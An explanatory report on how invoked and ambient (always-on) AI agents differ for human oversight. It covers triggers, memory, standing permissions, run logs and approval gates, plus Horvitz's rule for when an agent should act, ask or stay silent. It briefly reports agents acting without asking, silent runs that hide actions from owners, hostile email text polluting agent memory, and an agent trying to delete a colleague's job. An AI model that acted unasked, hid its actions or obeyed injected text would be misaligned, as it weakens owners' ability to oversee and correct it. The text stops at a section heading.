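# Invoked and Ambient AI Agents: How Each Design Affects Oversight

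## Invoked and ambient agents, and what it takes to oversee them

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that calls tools in a loop. A tool is any software the model can operate, such as a web browser, a mailbox, a payment form or a command line. On each pass through the loop, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then either writes a tool call or ends the loop with a final answer. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next pass. Since an agent can send emails and spend money, somebody has to be able to check what it did.

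Agents differ in what starts this loop. An invoked agent starts work only when a person, or a program that a person has just run, explicitly calls it. An ambient agent stays deployed, and timers or events trigger it without a new human request. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes both kinds in the home of Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru. Kurian can type a prompt to have an agent vacuum particular rooms. He is also building "Pantry Brain", which tracks the expiry dates of groceries and sends a reminder before food goes off. The vacuuming is invoked, while the reminder is ambient because an approaching expiry date triggers it without anyone asking.

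An agent's trigger is whatever starts it, which may be a human message, a clock, an incoming email, another agent or a webhook (an automatic message from one program to another). A run is the stretch of work from the trigger until the agent stops or goes back to sleep. It takes place within a session, the transcript of messages and tool calls. Invoked and ambient agents have much in common. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026), always-on agents use the same core loop as other agents and spend most of their time asleep.

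### Where the term comes from

The term "ambient agent" goes back to two posts by Harrison Chase, chief executive of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. In *UX for Agents, Part 2*, published on 2 August 2024, Chase (2024) complained that chat requires the user to think of messaging the AI and usually allows only one task at a time. Chase reasoned that if agents ran in the background, people would tolerate slower answers, the agents could work more carefully, and many could run at once. Users would have to trust the agents, so Chase proposed showing every step and letting the user return to one, such as step 4 of 10, correct it, and have the agent continue from there. Chase described this as a move from a human "in-the-loop", whom the agent waits for, to a human "on-the-loop", who can watch and step in.

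On 14 January 2025, Chase (2025) defined ambient agents in *Introducing ambient agents* as agents that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly". Chase gave them two characteristics: several can run simultaneously, and human messages are not their only trigger. An agent that also answers chat messages can therefore still be ambient.

In the same post Chase wrote that ambient agents need not be completely autonomous. They might notify a person, ask a question, or submit an action for review. Chase's example was an email assistant that drafts a reply and holds it until Chase approves or edits it. Such a hold is an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person allows it. Chase repeated in a later talk that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous", according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*. In that talk Chase also said these agents are awkward to supervise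 because thousands of them might be at work in the background "without you knowing that they're running".

Other writers use different terms, which do not always refer to the same systems. Vendors prefer "always-on", and researchers who study interfaces prefer "proactive". *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, defines always-on agents by their persistence, meaning that information from earlier sessions can shape or authorise what they do next. By this definition, a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks is always-on even if it never starts by itself, but an ambient agent that wakes on a timer and keeps no memory is not.

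### How far ambient agents had spread by late 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps, was the first of these products to draw a large following. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name. When it took its present name about two months later, the project reported over 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like. By April 2026 it had more than 3 million monthly users but no customers among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents. People can use OpenClaw purely by messaging it, but its setup routine also creates one ambient job, a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

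The large companies followed within months. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which a team builds once and shares. They can run on a schedule or pick up requests in Slack, the workplace chat service. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of an agent that collects figures every Friday and sends colleagues a report. Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May. Customers can give Spark recurring tasks or triggers, such as searching each monthly card statement for new subscription fees, and it keeps working when the laptop is closed, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Gizmodo's *Google comes for OpenClaw with Gemini Spark, a personal AI agent* describes a demonstration in which Spark kept a list of what each guest was bringing to a block party and updated it whenever a relevant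 email arrived.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). OpenAI released Dots on 29 September, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as "always-on agents" that make progress on a goal between conversations. Anthropic released a preview of its own agent, Claude Duet, on 21 October, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026).

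OpenAI first offered dots on its more expensive subscriptions and left them off by default for large organisations. On 2 December, it made them available to Plus subscribers worldwide and turned them on by default on the Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The default for companies therefore changed in nine weeks from having no such agents to having them unless an administrator turns them off.

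These announcements show who can use an ambient agent, but not who does. Google's figure of more than 900 million monthly users covers the whole Gemini app, including people who only type questions into it. As late as September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described agents like OpenClaw as popular with programmers but not yet widely used.

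### Four questions for an overseer

Overseeability is how well people can find out what an agent did and why, judge whether it was allowed, and stop it in time. Suppose an agent emails a supplier from a customer's account at night to cancel an order. The customer's staff need answers to four questions.

1. Who or what caused this action? Answering this is attribution: linking the email to the agent that sent it, the trigger that started the run, the permission that made sending possible, and the responsible person behind all of these.
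2. What record exists? An audit log is a record of the agent's actions that lets someone else reconstruct and check them later. A chat history that one employee can read and delete is a poor substitute.
3. Was the action within the task? The standard here is what the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, decided. Perhaps the company set the agent up to summarise supplier emails and someone later let it answer them. Scope creep is growth of this kind when it goes beyond what the principal decided.
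4. How soon would anyone know? Detection delay is the time between an unintended action and the moment a responsible person learns of it. If that is the next morning, a phone call may save the order. After a month it probably won't.

A company can have good answers to some of these questions but not others. For example, it may have a perfect log of the cancellation but first hear about it from the supplier because nobody reads the log.

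### Six properties inside one contrast

By definition, invoked and ambient agents differ only in what triggers them. In practice, people use the two words to describe bundles of design choices, at least six of which affect oversight.

| Property | What it concerns | Usual for an invoked agent | Usual for an ambient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts a run | A person's message or command | A clock, an email, a change in an app |
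| Attendance | Whether a person watches the run | Someone watches, at least at first | Nobody watches |
| Lifetime | How long the agent stays deployed | Until the task is done | Until someone switches it off |
| Memory | What carries over from earlier runs | Little beyond the conversation | Notes, preferences, unfinished tasks |
| Standing permissions | Access that stays valid for every later run until someone withdraws it | Few; the user grants access for the task | Many; the agent needs them to work alone |
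| Reporting | How results reach a person | A reply where the person asked | A notification, a digest, or silence |

An agent's trigger can change while its instructions and tools stay the same. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a developer can type a request or save a prompt together with the code and connections it needs. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, a schedule, a call from another program, or an event on GitHub can start the saved version.

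Attendance is the property that people most often confuse with the trigger. In *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, Keverenge (2026) points out that ChatGPT Work, an invoked agent, can spend hours on an assignment after a user hands it over. Tasks in OpenAI's Codex Cloud continue while the user's computer is asleep. Someone who starts a long job on Friday evening and looks at it on Saturday evening has left an invoked agent unattended for a day. An ambient agent, however, can be closely supervised. In a demonstration that Keverenge describes, a Dot detected that its user was working through dinner and suggested two meals with prices. After the user chose one, it still waited for approval before placing the order. Users can also write rules that block particular actions or require approval, and if every step requires approval, an ambient agent does only what its user has just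 allowed.

Memory and permissions also vary among both invoked and ambient agents. OpenClaw can run a scheduled check in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation, while many invoked assistants remember their users for months. Muse's users decide whether it may only read their mail or also send it, and Meta lets them change that choice at any time. Until they change it, the same permission applies whether Muse starts on its own or responds to a typed request. Ambient agents also differ in how they report. An OpenClaw check that finds nothing can end without a message, whereas Google's Daily Brief, a background agent that reads a subscriber's inbox and calendar, delivers a digest every morning. A subscriber may well get updates from Daily Brief more regularly than from an invoked agent halfway through a long job.

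Some agents are hard to classify as invoked or ambient. OpenAI describes an agent that its product team built to answer employees' questions in Slack channels. A human message starts each run, but an employee who asks a question in the channel may be hoping a colleague will answer and may not know the agent is there. That employee has not explicitly called the agent, so the run is ambient.

Comparisons of the two designs should separate these properties, because the remedy depends on which one makes oversight harder. If ambient agents turn out to be harder to oversee because they hold broad standing permissions, narrowing those permissions would help, as it would for invoked agents. But changing permissions won't solve the problem if the cause is the absence of a human request.

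### Two opposing expectations

On one view, oversight depends on a human request. The request comes from an identifiable person at a known time, its wording gives a standard for judging what the agent did, and the person who made it is usually waiting for the result. An ambient run may have only an instruction that someone wrote long before. Ding and colleagues make a technical argument that supports this view. When an agent starts afresh with each task, a designer can assess each task separately and conclude that the agent is behaving well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. That reasoning fails once stored information can authorise later actions, for instance when a saved credential still grants access after the user meant it to lapse. Because this argument is about memory, it applies equally to an invoked assistant with a long memory, and it counts against ambient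 agents only to the extent that they remember more.

The contrary view is that a fixed list of background jobs is easier to inspect than scattered individual use. Much of an ambient agent's work is written down before it happens. One command in OpenClaw lists every automation job, including disabled ones, and each job has its own schedule, prompt and run history. Administrators of OpenAI's workspace agents can see every agent's configuration, updates and runs, and can suspend an agent. Muse shows its user what it plans to do as well as what it has done. If a thousand employees each ask an agent for something different every day, their employer can review the work only afterwards, across a great many conversations.

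A file of instructions or a job list can't show exactly what an agent will do unsupervised, though enthusiasts of this second view have claimed that it can. The website mythos.one praised an earlier OpenClaw file of standing instructions because anyone could read it and "know exactly what the agent will do unsupervised". OpenClaw has since replaced that file with the job list, and its documentation shows why neither allows such exact prediction. An agent can rewrite its own notes for a job while the job is running, and some unattended work, such as the follow-up to a background command, needs no scheduled job. Even a complete list would mostly determine when an agent runs and what it should look into. The model still chooses the actions during the run, as it does after a one-line request that starts a day of work.

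## What starts a run and what carries over to the next

Suppose a timber supplier emails a small furniture workshop at 02:12 on a Sunday, asking to move Tuesday's delivery to Thursday. The workshop's owner has an AI agent that can read and send email from the owner's account and edit the workshop's calendar. The agent replies that Thursday is fine and moves the calendar entry. The owner might have asked for this at 10:00 on Monday, or the agent might have started running at 02:30 on Sunday, found the email and done both unasked. The reply and the calendar entry could be identical in either case, so an overseer who wants to know how they came about has to look at the run that produced them.

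### The invoked run at 10:00

On Monday morning the owner reads the supplier's email and types a request for the agent to tell the supplier that Thursday is fine and move the delivery in the calendar. The agent's software opens a session and assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes. The context usually contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the owner's request and whatever the product has stored about the owner. On its first pass the model writes a call that searches the mailbox, and the software adds the supplier's email to the context. The model sends the reply on the second pass, changes the calendar on the third and writes its answer to the owner on the fourth. The owner reads the answer, perhaps glances at the calendar, and closes the window.

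Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex follow this pattern, according to The Typical Set's *Your agent framework is a chatbot*. There is one source of events (the keyboard), one agent, and one session, which stays in memory until the user exits. The system relies on the owner to decide when the agent should start, hold back a second request until the first is done, notice if the program crashes, and remember to ask again. Software has to do all of this when the owner is asleep.

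### The ambient run at 02:30

Anthropic's guide to always-on agents describes a cycle in which an event arrives, a session starts, the loop runs, the run saves information about what happened, and the agent goes back to sleep. The model processes no text while the agent sleeps.

In the workshop, a timer fires at 02:30. The software starts a run with an instruction the owner wrote months ago to check the inbox and calendar and deal with routine changes, and adds the agent's stored notes to the context. From here the loop works as it does on Monday, except that the model must first find out whether there is anything to do. It finds the supplier's email, judges that a two-day delay is routine, replies, and edits the calendar. The agent then saves a note that the delivery has moved. Without that note or some other sign that the email needs no answer, the agent might reply to it again in the next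 run, at 03:00.

A timer started this run at 02:30. OpenClaw's *Automations* also describes a Gmail connection that starts the agent when a message arrives. With that connection, the email would have started the run at about 02:12. When a timer starts the run, the recorded trigger explains why the agent was running at 02:30 but not why it wrote to the supplier. To learn that, someone has to read what the agent found during the session.

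### The five parts around the loop

According to Anthropic's guide, the architecture around the loop has five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox exists because it is risky to let every source of events call the agent directly. According to the guide, two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event entirely. If the supplier sends a correction ("sorry, Friday") a minute after the first email, one run might accept Thursday while another accepts Friday, and the calendar would show whichever edit came last. In Anthropic's simplest design, a small program called a handler writes each incoming event to a durable list, usually a database table, and a background worker picks events up from there. The list also keeps each event's status. If a single worker takes the events in turn, the second run starts with the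 first run's note and can correct the date. An overseer can also use the list to see which events the agent received but did not act on. An invoked agent leaves no such record, because an email that the owner reads and ignores never reaches it.

An inbox can preserve an event through a crash, but it can't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose the computer fails after the agent has replied to the supplier but before it has edited the calendar. If a timed job is interrupted before it delivers its result, OpenClaw retries it once and asks the agent to check what it had already done, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*. OpenClaw does not guarantee that an interrupted action happens exactly once, so the supplier might get two replies. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, is more cautious and keeps an interrupted run paused until a person reviews it, according to the company's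 *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. The supplier then gets one reply, but the calendar stays wrong until somebody looks. At 10:00 on Monday, the owner would see the crash and could check both the reply and the calendar.

Timers are necessary because a sleeping agent cannot wake itself. In OpenClaw, the scheduler runs in the Gateway, the program that hosts the agent, and keeps its jobs in a database that survives restarts. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* warns that timers kept only in the agent's working memory are lost when the hosting platform unloads the agent. An agent that had promised to follow up with the supplier on Friday would then not do it, and no error would appear.

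A stored timer can still fail to start a run on time if the computer is off. By default, Hermes runs a missed calendar-style job late only if the delay is no more than half the job's period, and it keeps that limit between two minutes and two hours. If the workshop's computer is off for the three hours after a weekly report is due, the report waits until the following week. An overseer can detect the missed run because the schedule shows when it was due. An invoked agent has no such schedule, so a week of inactivity may mean that nobody asked it for anything.

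Some products put timers inside an invoked session. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes how a developer in Claude Code can have a prompt repeat at an interval, for instance to check on a long software build. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in Hermes. The repeated prompt enters the conversation as an ordinary user message, but only when the agent is idle. A message from the real user goes first, and several missed repetitions merge into one. Each repetition is an ambient run, even if the person who opened the session is still watching.

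### What the agent remembers

Memory determines what a run starts with, and OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* shows how much this can vary within one product. A job can run in the agent's main conversation, in isolation with a new transcript each time, or in a named session that builds up over many runs. It can also read a limited portion of the conversation in which someone created the job, and post its result back there.

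*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines a risk of shared conversations in OpenClaw and similar systems. These systems ran background checks in the same session as the user's chat, so whatever the agent read during a check entered the context of later conversations, even if the user saw only a small part of it. The paper shows that hostile text can influence the agent's later behaviour this way. In the workshop, a sentence in a supplier's email could affect the answer to an unrelated question on Monday, even though the owner had never opened the email.

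Isolation closes that route, but it may also deprive the agent of information it needs. Suppose the owner mentioned in chat on Saturday that nobody will be at the workshop on Thursday. In an isolated run at 02:30, the agent won't know this unless it saved the remark somewhere, so it may accept a Thursday delivery that nobody can receive.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw's memory as plain text files in the agent's workspace, with a log for each day and a separate file for long-term facts, preferences and decisions. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software prompts the agent to write down what should last, then compresses the conversation. Memory between sessions was "fairly unreliable" in the paper's experiments, though the researchers expected it to improve quickly. An overseer can read these files, but they contain only what the model wrote down, so a full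 transcript is better evidence. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, keeps a full transcript by storing the session log outside the model's context, where software can retrieve events that are no longer in that context.

Ding and colleagues propose six properties to check in a single remembered item, such as a note the workshop's agent might save that "this supplier may change delivery dates by email".

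- Authority: what permits this note to influence an action?
- Scope: does it cover only timber deliveries, or everything this supplier sends?
- Mutability: can the owner revise it, and does it ever lapse?
- Provenance: did the owner say it, or did the agent infer it from one email?
- Recoverability: if the note is wrong, can the owner reverse what the agent did because of it?
- Actionability: is it a piece of evidence, or does the agent treat it as an order?

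An invoked assistant could store the same note, but it would have less reason to rely on the note because the owner tells it on Monday what they want for this particular delivery.

### Permissions and results while nobody is there

When the owner is present, the agent can ask before it sends anything. In isolated scheduled runs, OpenClaw tells the model that nobody is present to clarify or approve, so the owner has to grant most permissions in advance. Without stored permissions, an agent would either stop at every sensitive step until the owner returned or have all of the owner's access in every run.

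OpenClaw stores a list of allowed tools with each new job that can use tools. An agent that creates a job can grant it only the tools the agent has at that moment, and the agent can't widen the list later. If an authorised person creates the job, it may use all tools unless the person names specific ones.

When a scheduled run tries to execute a command that needs approval, OpenClaw sends the owner a request and the run waits. If the owner answers "Always allow", later runs of the job can proceed without a new request, so a command executed at 02:30 on a Sunday may have been approved several weeks earlier. The agent needs memory to stop halfway through a task and resume. Chase explains that LangChain's software saves the agent's state after each action so that it can pause for a person.

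The outbox covers the last part of the cycle, how the agent's work reaches the user. An invoked agent replies where the owner asked, but an ambient agent needs a delivery setting. OpenClaw can send the result to a chat or a webhook, or not send it. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the run history records separately whether the work succeeded and whether the message about it arrived. If the work succeeds but delivery fails, Hermes can deliver the finished result without running the agent again. In OpenClaw, switching a one-time job back on after such a failure repeats the work. For the workshop, an owner who only wanted to see the report could end up sending the supplier a second email.

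When it is unclear whether a message went out, neither product automatically resends it. This avoids duplicates, but the owner may never hear about an action the agent completed. Messages that do arrive can be overlooked among many others. Chase's team first had its agents report through Slack, found that unanswered notifications piled up, and then built an "Agent Inbox", a separate list of everything still waiting for a person.

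### OpenClaw's Proactive check

OpenClaw, a working product, combines these parts in its default job, the "Proactive check", which replaced an earlier mechanism called the heartbeat. OpenClaw describes inbox checks every 30 minutes and calendar monitoring as natural uses for periodic jobs, and the workshop's agent does both.

Setup creates the job once, for one agent. The job runs in the agent's main conversation, waits until the agent is idle, and reports to the owner by direct message. The owner can edit the job like any other, and if the owner deletes it, OpenClaw does not create it again. Each job also has a private notepad called scratch, which can hold a checklist. The check does not run if someone has deliberately left the checklist empty, but it does run if there is no checklist, so a model checks for things to do even when the owner has never written any instructions.

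At the normal interval of 30 minutes, the agent wakes 48 times a day, or 17,520 times a year. An overseer who spent a minute on each run would need 292 hours a year, more than seven 40-hour weeks. These figures are maximums because the idle rule can delay runs. The rule covers the whole agent, including its other jobs, and OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* warns that on a busy shared agent the work may wait indefinitely. Owners can also set active hours, but the default job has none, so a check at 02:30 on a Sunday is normal. With active hours from 08:00 to 22:00, the agent would make at most 28 checks a day, and the supplier's email would wait until Sunday morning.

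When a check finds nothing to report, the model returns the marker NO_REPLY and OpenClaw sends no message. OpenClaw still records the run in its history, marked as intentional silence so that nobody mistakes it for a failed delivery. If a check doesn't start because it falls outside active hours, OpenClaw shows "Skipped" as the job's latest result but adds no entry to the history.

A silent check looks the same to the owner whether the agent did nothing or did something it considered too minor to mention. The workshop's agent might email the supplier an answer, treat the change as routine, and return NO_REPLY. The calendar would be correct, but the owner would get no message about it or the email. The run history would list a check at 02:30, but someone would have to open its transcript to see the reply to the supplier, and that check might be one of 48 entries for the day.

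### What an overseer can find out at each step

| Step | Owner asks at 10:00 on Monday | Agent wakes at 02:30 on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Nothing to inspect, as the request does not exist yet | A job with a schedule, an instruction and, in OpenClaw, a list of allowed tools |
| Trigger | A known person, a time, and words about this delivery | A named job and a time, but no human decision about this delivery |
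| Context | The request and a conversation the owner took part in | The instruction, notes and perhaps emails the owner has never read |
| Tool calls | The owner can watch and interrupt | The same calls, with nobody there to interrupt them |
| Result | An answer the owner is waiting for | A message, or silence on record |
| After the run | A transcript among the owner's other chats | An entry beside earlier runs of the same job, and the time of the next one |

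Most importantly, there is no evidence at 02:30 that anyone wanted the delivery on Thursday. On Monday the owner made that decision and the agent carried it out, but on Sunday the agent made it under an instruction that doesn't mention timber or Thursday. An overseer can check whether the instruction covers the email, but "routine changes" is open to interpretation, and the owner was not there to say what it meant.

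A human request can also leave the decision to the agent. If the owner had typed "sort out the timber email", the agent would have had to decide whether to accept Thursday, and an overseer would have had hardly any standard for judging the reply. A standing instruction can provide a clearer standard. An overseer could check every reply the agent has sent against the rule "Accept delays of up to three days if the calendar is free, and otherwise ask me". People have reason to write an instruction carefully when it will govern thousands of runs, though neither product requires them to.

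OpenClaw's job list also lets an overseer act before a job runs. It shows whether each job is active, when it last ran and with what result, and when a timed job will run next. On Saturday afternoon, a bookkeeper with the right access could see that the agent's inbox check is due overnight, read its instruction, and switch it off. The job's history also lets an overseer compare runs, which is hard to do with one-off requests. If a check has sent no email in 300 runs and sends four in the next one, anyone who looks can easily see the change.

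The list is useful only to people who know it exists. OpenClaw keeps a job even when its owner deletes the conversation in which it began, and warns the owner that the job may continue. The standard list leaves out disabled jobs, so the overseer has to ask for those separately.

OpenClaw has a procedure that restores some of the human decision that was missing on Sunday. When someone makes much the same request several times, the agent offers to turn it into a scheduled job. It first restates the schedule and the task in plain words. If the person agrees, it creates the job, immediately runs it once as a visible test, and removes it if the test fails. By then the person has seen the agent do the task several times on request and once as a job. The workshop's owner would therefore have read some of the agent's replies to suppliers before it began to write them at night. But if the emails that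 arrived that week all asked to move a delivery by a day or two, the owner would have learned little about how the agent responds when a supplier wants to halve the order.

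## When an agent should act, ask or stay silent

When the workshop's agent found the supplier's email at 02:30 on Sunday, it accepted the new delivery date. It could instead have asked the owner or left the email alone. To judge that choice, an overseer needs to know how likely the owner was to want delivery on Thursday, how much harm a wrong reply could do, and how hard it would have been to get an answer while the owner was asleep.

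In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) explained a rule for when an agent should act, ask or stay silent. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz used the example of LookOut, an experimental add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program.

### LookOut's rule for acting

LookOut analysed each email when the user opened it. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule something. When LookOut acted, it looked for a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it couldn't identify a day, it might show a whole week instead. In this mode LookOut was ambient, because opening an email is not a request for help with scheduling. It was also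 attended, because the user was looking at the screen.

Horvitz's rule compares the expected value of acting with the expected value of doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, given what the software has observed. Four outcomes are possible, and each has a value:

- the software acts, and the user wanted it to;
- the software acts, and the user did not want it to;
- the software does nothing, although the user wanted it to act;
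- the software does nothing, and the user wanted nothing.

The expected value of acting is p times the first value plus (1 − p) times the second. For doing nothing, it is p times the third plus (1 − p) times the fourth. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold p*:

p* = C / (C + B)

C is the loss from acting wrongly, the fourth value minus the second. B is the loss from failing to act, the first value minus the third. If p is above the threshold, the software should act.

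Suppose a wanted reply to the supplier is worth 1, an unwanted reply is worth −4, and doing nothing is worth 0 in either case. Then C is 4, B is 1, and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the agent is 90% sure that the owner wants Thursday, replying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so it should reply. At 70%, replying is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so it should leave the email alone.

Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and that a missed one is worse when the user is in a hurry. What the action does matters even more. LookOut's mistakes mostly put an unwanted window on the screen, but the workshop can't take back an email once the supplier has read it. If the workshop's agent only looks up a date, a wrong guess might be a tenth as bad as a missed action, and the threshold for acting falls to about 9%. If a wrong reply could lose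 the workshop a customer and is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold rises to 95%.

An overseer can use the rule to separate two kinds of mistake. The agent may have misjudged what the owner wanted, or it may have judged this correctly but underestimated the damage a wrong reply would do. LookOut let its users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the thresholds directly. The workshop's instruction to "deal with routine changes" includes no values or thresholds, so the model has to supply both the probability and the values of the outcomes.

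LookOut also had a cautious setting that would suit current agents. In this setting, it acted only when the user clicked its icon. A red check mark showed when it would otherwise have acted, and hovering over the icon showed a summary of the action. Users could compare LookOut's guesses with what they wanted before letting it act.

### Where asking fits

Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than taking a wanted action without asking, because the person has to stop and answer. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the person wants the action is neither high nor low.

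Suppose asking the workshop's owner a question carries a penalty of 0.2 for the interruption, whatever the answer, and the owner always answers correctly. Asking is then worth 0.8 if the owner wants the reply and −0.2 if not.

| Probability that the owner wants the reply | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | −0.1 | 0 | Stay silent |
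| 50% | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Ask |
| 98% | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0 | Act |

An agent that can ask has two thresholds instead of the single one at 80%. It should stay silent below 20%, ask between 20% and 95%, and act above 95%. At 90%, it should ask, whereas an agent that can't ask should reply to the supplier.

The cost of asking depends partly on whether the owner is available. On Monday at 10:00 the owner can answer in seconds. At 02:30 the agent would have to wake the owner or wait, and waiting is a problem if the supplier needs an answer quickly. If a question costs 0.4, the range in which the agent should ask shrinks to between 40% and 90%. At a cost of 0.8 the range disappears, and the agent should act above 80% and stay silent below it. An agent whose principal is hard to reach therefore has reason to stay silent more often and also to act alone more often. This is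 a disadvantage of unattended agents, including invoked ones left to work overnight.

An agent that can wait may also choose a better moment to interrupt. Horvitz's team found that people read longer emails for more time before calling LookOut, so the team made LookOut wait longer before offering help with those messages. If nobody answered an offer, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared. The workshop's supplier can probably wait until breakfast, when a question on the owner's phone might disrupt the owner no more than one at the keyboard.

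### How well an agent can judge what someone wants

A request is strong evidence of what a person wants, but it seldom specifies every action the agent takes in response. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The user clearly wanted a job cancelled, but the agent had much weaker evidence that they meant this one, which might have belonged to a colleague. Horvitz's rule therefore applies to an invoked agent that guesses at such details as much as it does to an ambient one.

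An ambient agent has to infer the goal as well. *Proactive Agent* (2024) describes agents that observe events on a user's computer and propose tasks. It introduces ProactiveBench, a benchmark with 6,790 training events and 233 test events. Many of the events come from simulated settings, so they are a weak guide to how often real people would welcome the help. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) extends such tests to long tasks in which an agent must search through many documents to find a problem worth solving. *ProAgentBench* (2026) uses real-world data, and *HALO* (2026) bases its evaluation on human judgement.

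Another benchmark named *ProactiveBench* (2026) tests whether models ask for help when they need it. It adapts seven existing datasets into seven kinds of task that a model can't complete until a person does something. For example, the answer to a question about a picture may be hidden behind an object, and the model should ask the user to move it. The models tended to give up or invent an answer instead of asking. Hinting that they could ask made them ask more often but hardly improved their accuracy, and including earlier conversation or worked examples lowered accuracy. Training on suitable data helped. In the workshop, the equivalent failure would be an agent that ignores the supplier's email or guesses when a short question would have resolved the matter.

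Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in everyday use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. The data cover interactive sessions, in which somebody has started the work and can answer.

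Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, raise a deeper objection to rules like Horvitz's. Such rules assume that the software already has the right list of possible goals and relevant facts. Probabilities can express doubt about items on that list, but they can't reveal that something is missing. Suppose the owner has accepted every two-day delay for a year. The agent may estimate a 97% chance that Thursday is fine, which may be accurate for ordinary weeks. If the workshop is closed this Thursday and the agent doesn't consider closures a possibility, it will reply without asking. Kaur and colleagues add that acting early can remove the evidence of the misunderstanding. Once the agent has answered the email and changed the calendar, nothing is left in the inbox to prompt the owner to think about Thursday.

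The same paper draws on a model from workplace research that limits initiative by role. Prescribed duties are at the centre, and deviating from them is risky. Around them is a zone where people may use their initiative because others can still correct their mistakes. Initiative beyond that zone is overreach. A company could apply this to an agent by letting it rearrange internal meetings but not customer deliveries. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit doesn't improve the agent's understanding of the situation, but it does restrict the damage when the agent is confidently wrong.

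### Notify, question and review

Chase has ambient agents involve a person in three ways, depending on the situation. The agent notifies the user of something important that it has no authority to act on, such as a contract that only the user can sign. It asks a question when it lacks information, such as whether the user wants to attend a conference. It submits an action for review when a developer has decided in advance that the action is risky enough to require approval. The user can then approve the action, edit it, or tell the agent how to change it.

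An agent asks a question only if it notices its own uncertainty, but a fixed review happens either way. If the workshop's software holds every outgoing email for approval, the owner sees the reply about Thursday even when the agent is 97% sure. Fixed review is therefore the better protection against the confident mistakes that Kaur and colleagues describe. Chase goes further and writes that with explicit approval "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent", but this is true only if the person reads the email before approving it.

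OpenAI's Dots combine several kinds of limit. According to Keverenge, when a dot starts research on its own, it has only read-only tools, so it can't send or change anything. In Horvitz's terms, this makes a wrong guess less harmful and justifies acting on weak evidence. Users can write rules that block other work or require approval for it, and they can watch and redirect what a dot is doing on a screen called Activity View. Users must always do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

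With these limits, a dot in the workshop could read the supplier's email overnight, check the calendar, and have a suggestion ready by breakfast. Read-only access still exposes the agent to misleading or hostile text, which may influence its suggestions. The owner would then be approving a proposal without having seen what it was based on.

Products differ most when an action needs approval and nobody is there to give it. OpenClaw keeps the request open and pauses the run. Grok Bot, an agent from the AI company xAI, reviews each action before it runs and shows an approval card for those that need the user's consent. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that only the user's own messages count as a request, so text in an email or on a web page does not. In a live chat, the card stays open until the user answers. If a routine, a trigger or another bot started the work, the card expires after about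 ten minutes and the action does not run, according to xAI. At the workshop, a card that appeared at 02:30 would expire at about 02:40, and the supplier would get no reply until the owner asked the bot to try again.

An expired approval card may still offer the option to allow similar actions in future. An owner clearing up a missed request on Monday morning can therefore grant a standing permission without having run the original action and seen its result.

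Open WebUI, software for running AI models on one's own server, takes the opposite approach. Its scheduled tasks and messaging bots always proceed without asking, and Open WebUI's *approvals and plan mode* advises users to give them only work they would accept without an approval prompt. The safeguard is therefore the user's choice of task before the first run. Some products instead require a person to be present. The ChatGPT agent, which a user can invoke from a chat, has a "watch mode" that requires supervision on certain websites, according to OpenAI. An agent working at 02:30 could meet that requirement only if its owner were awake to supervise it.

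### Why most alerts can be wrong

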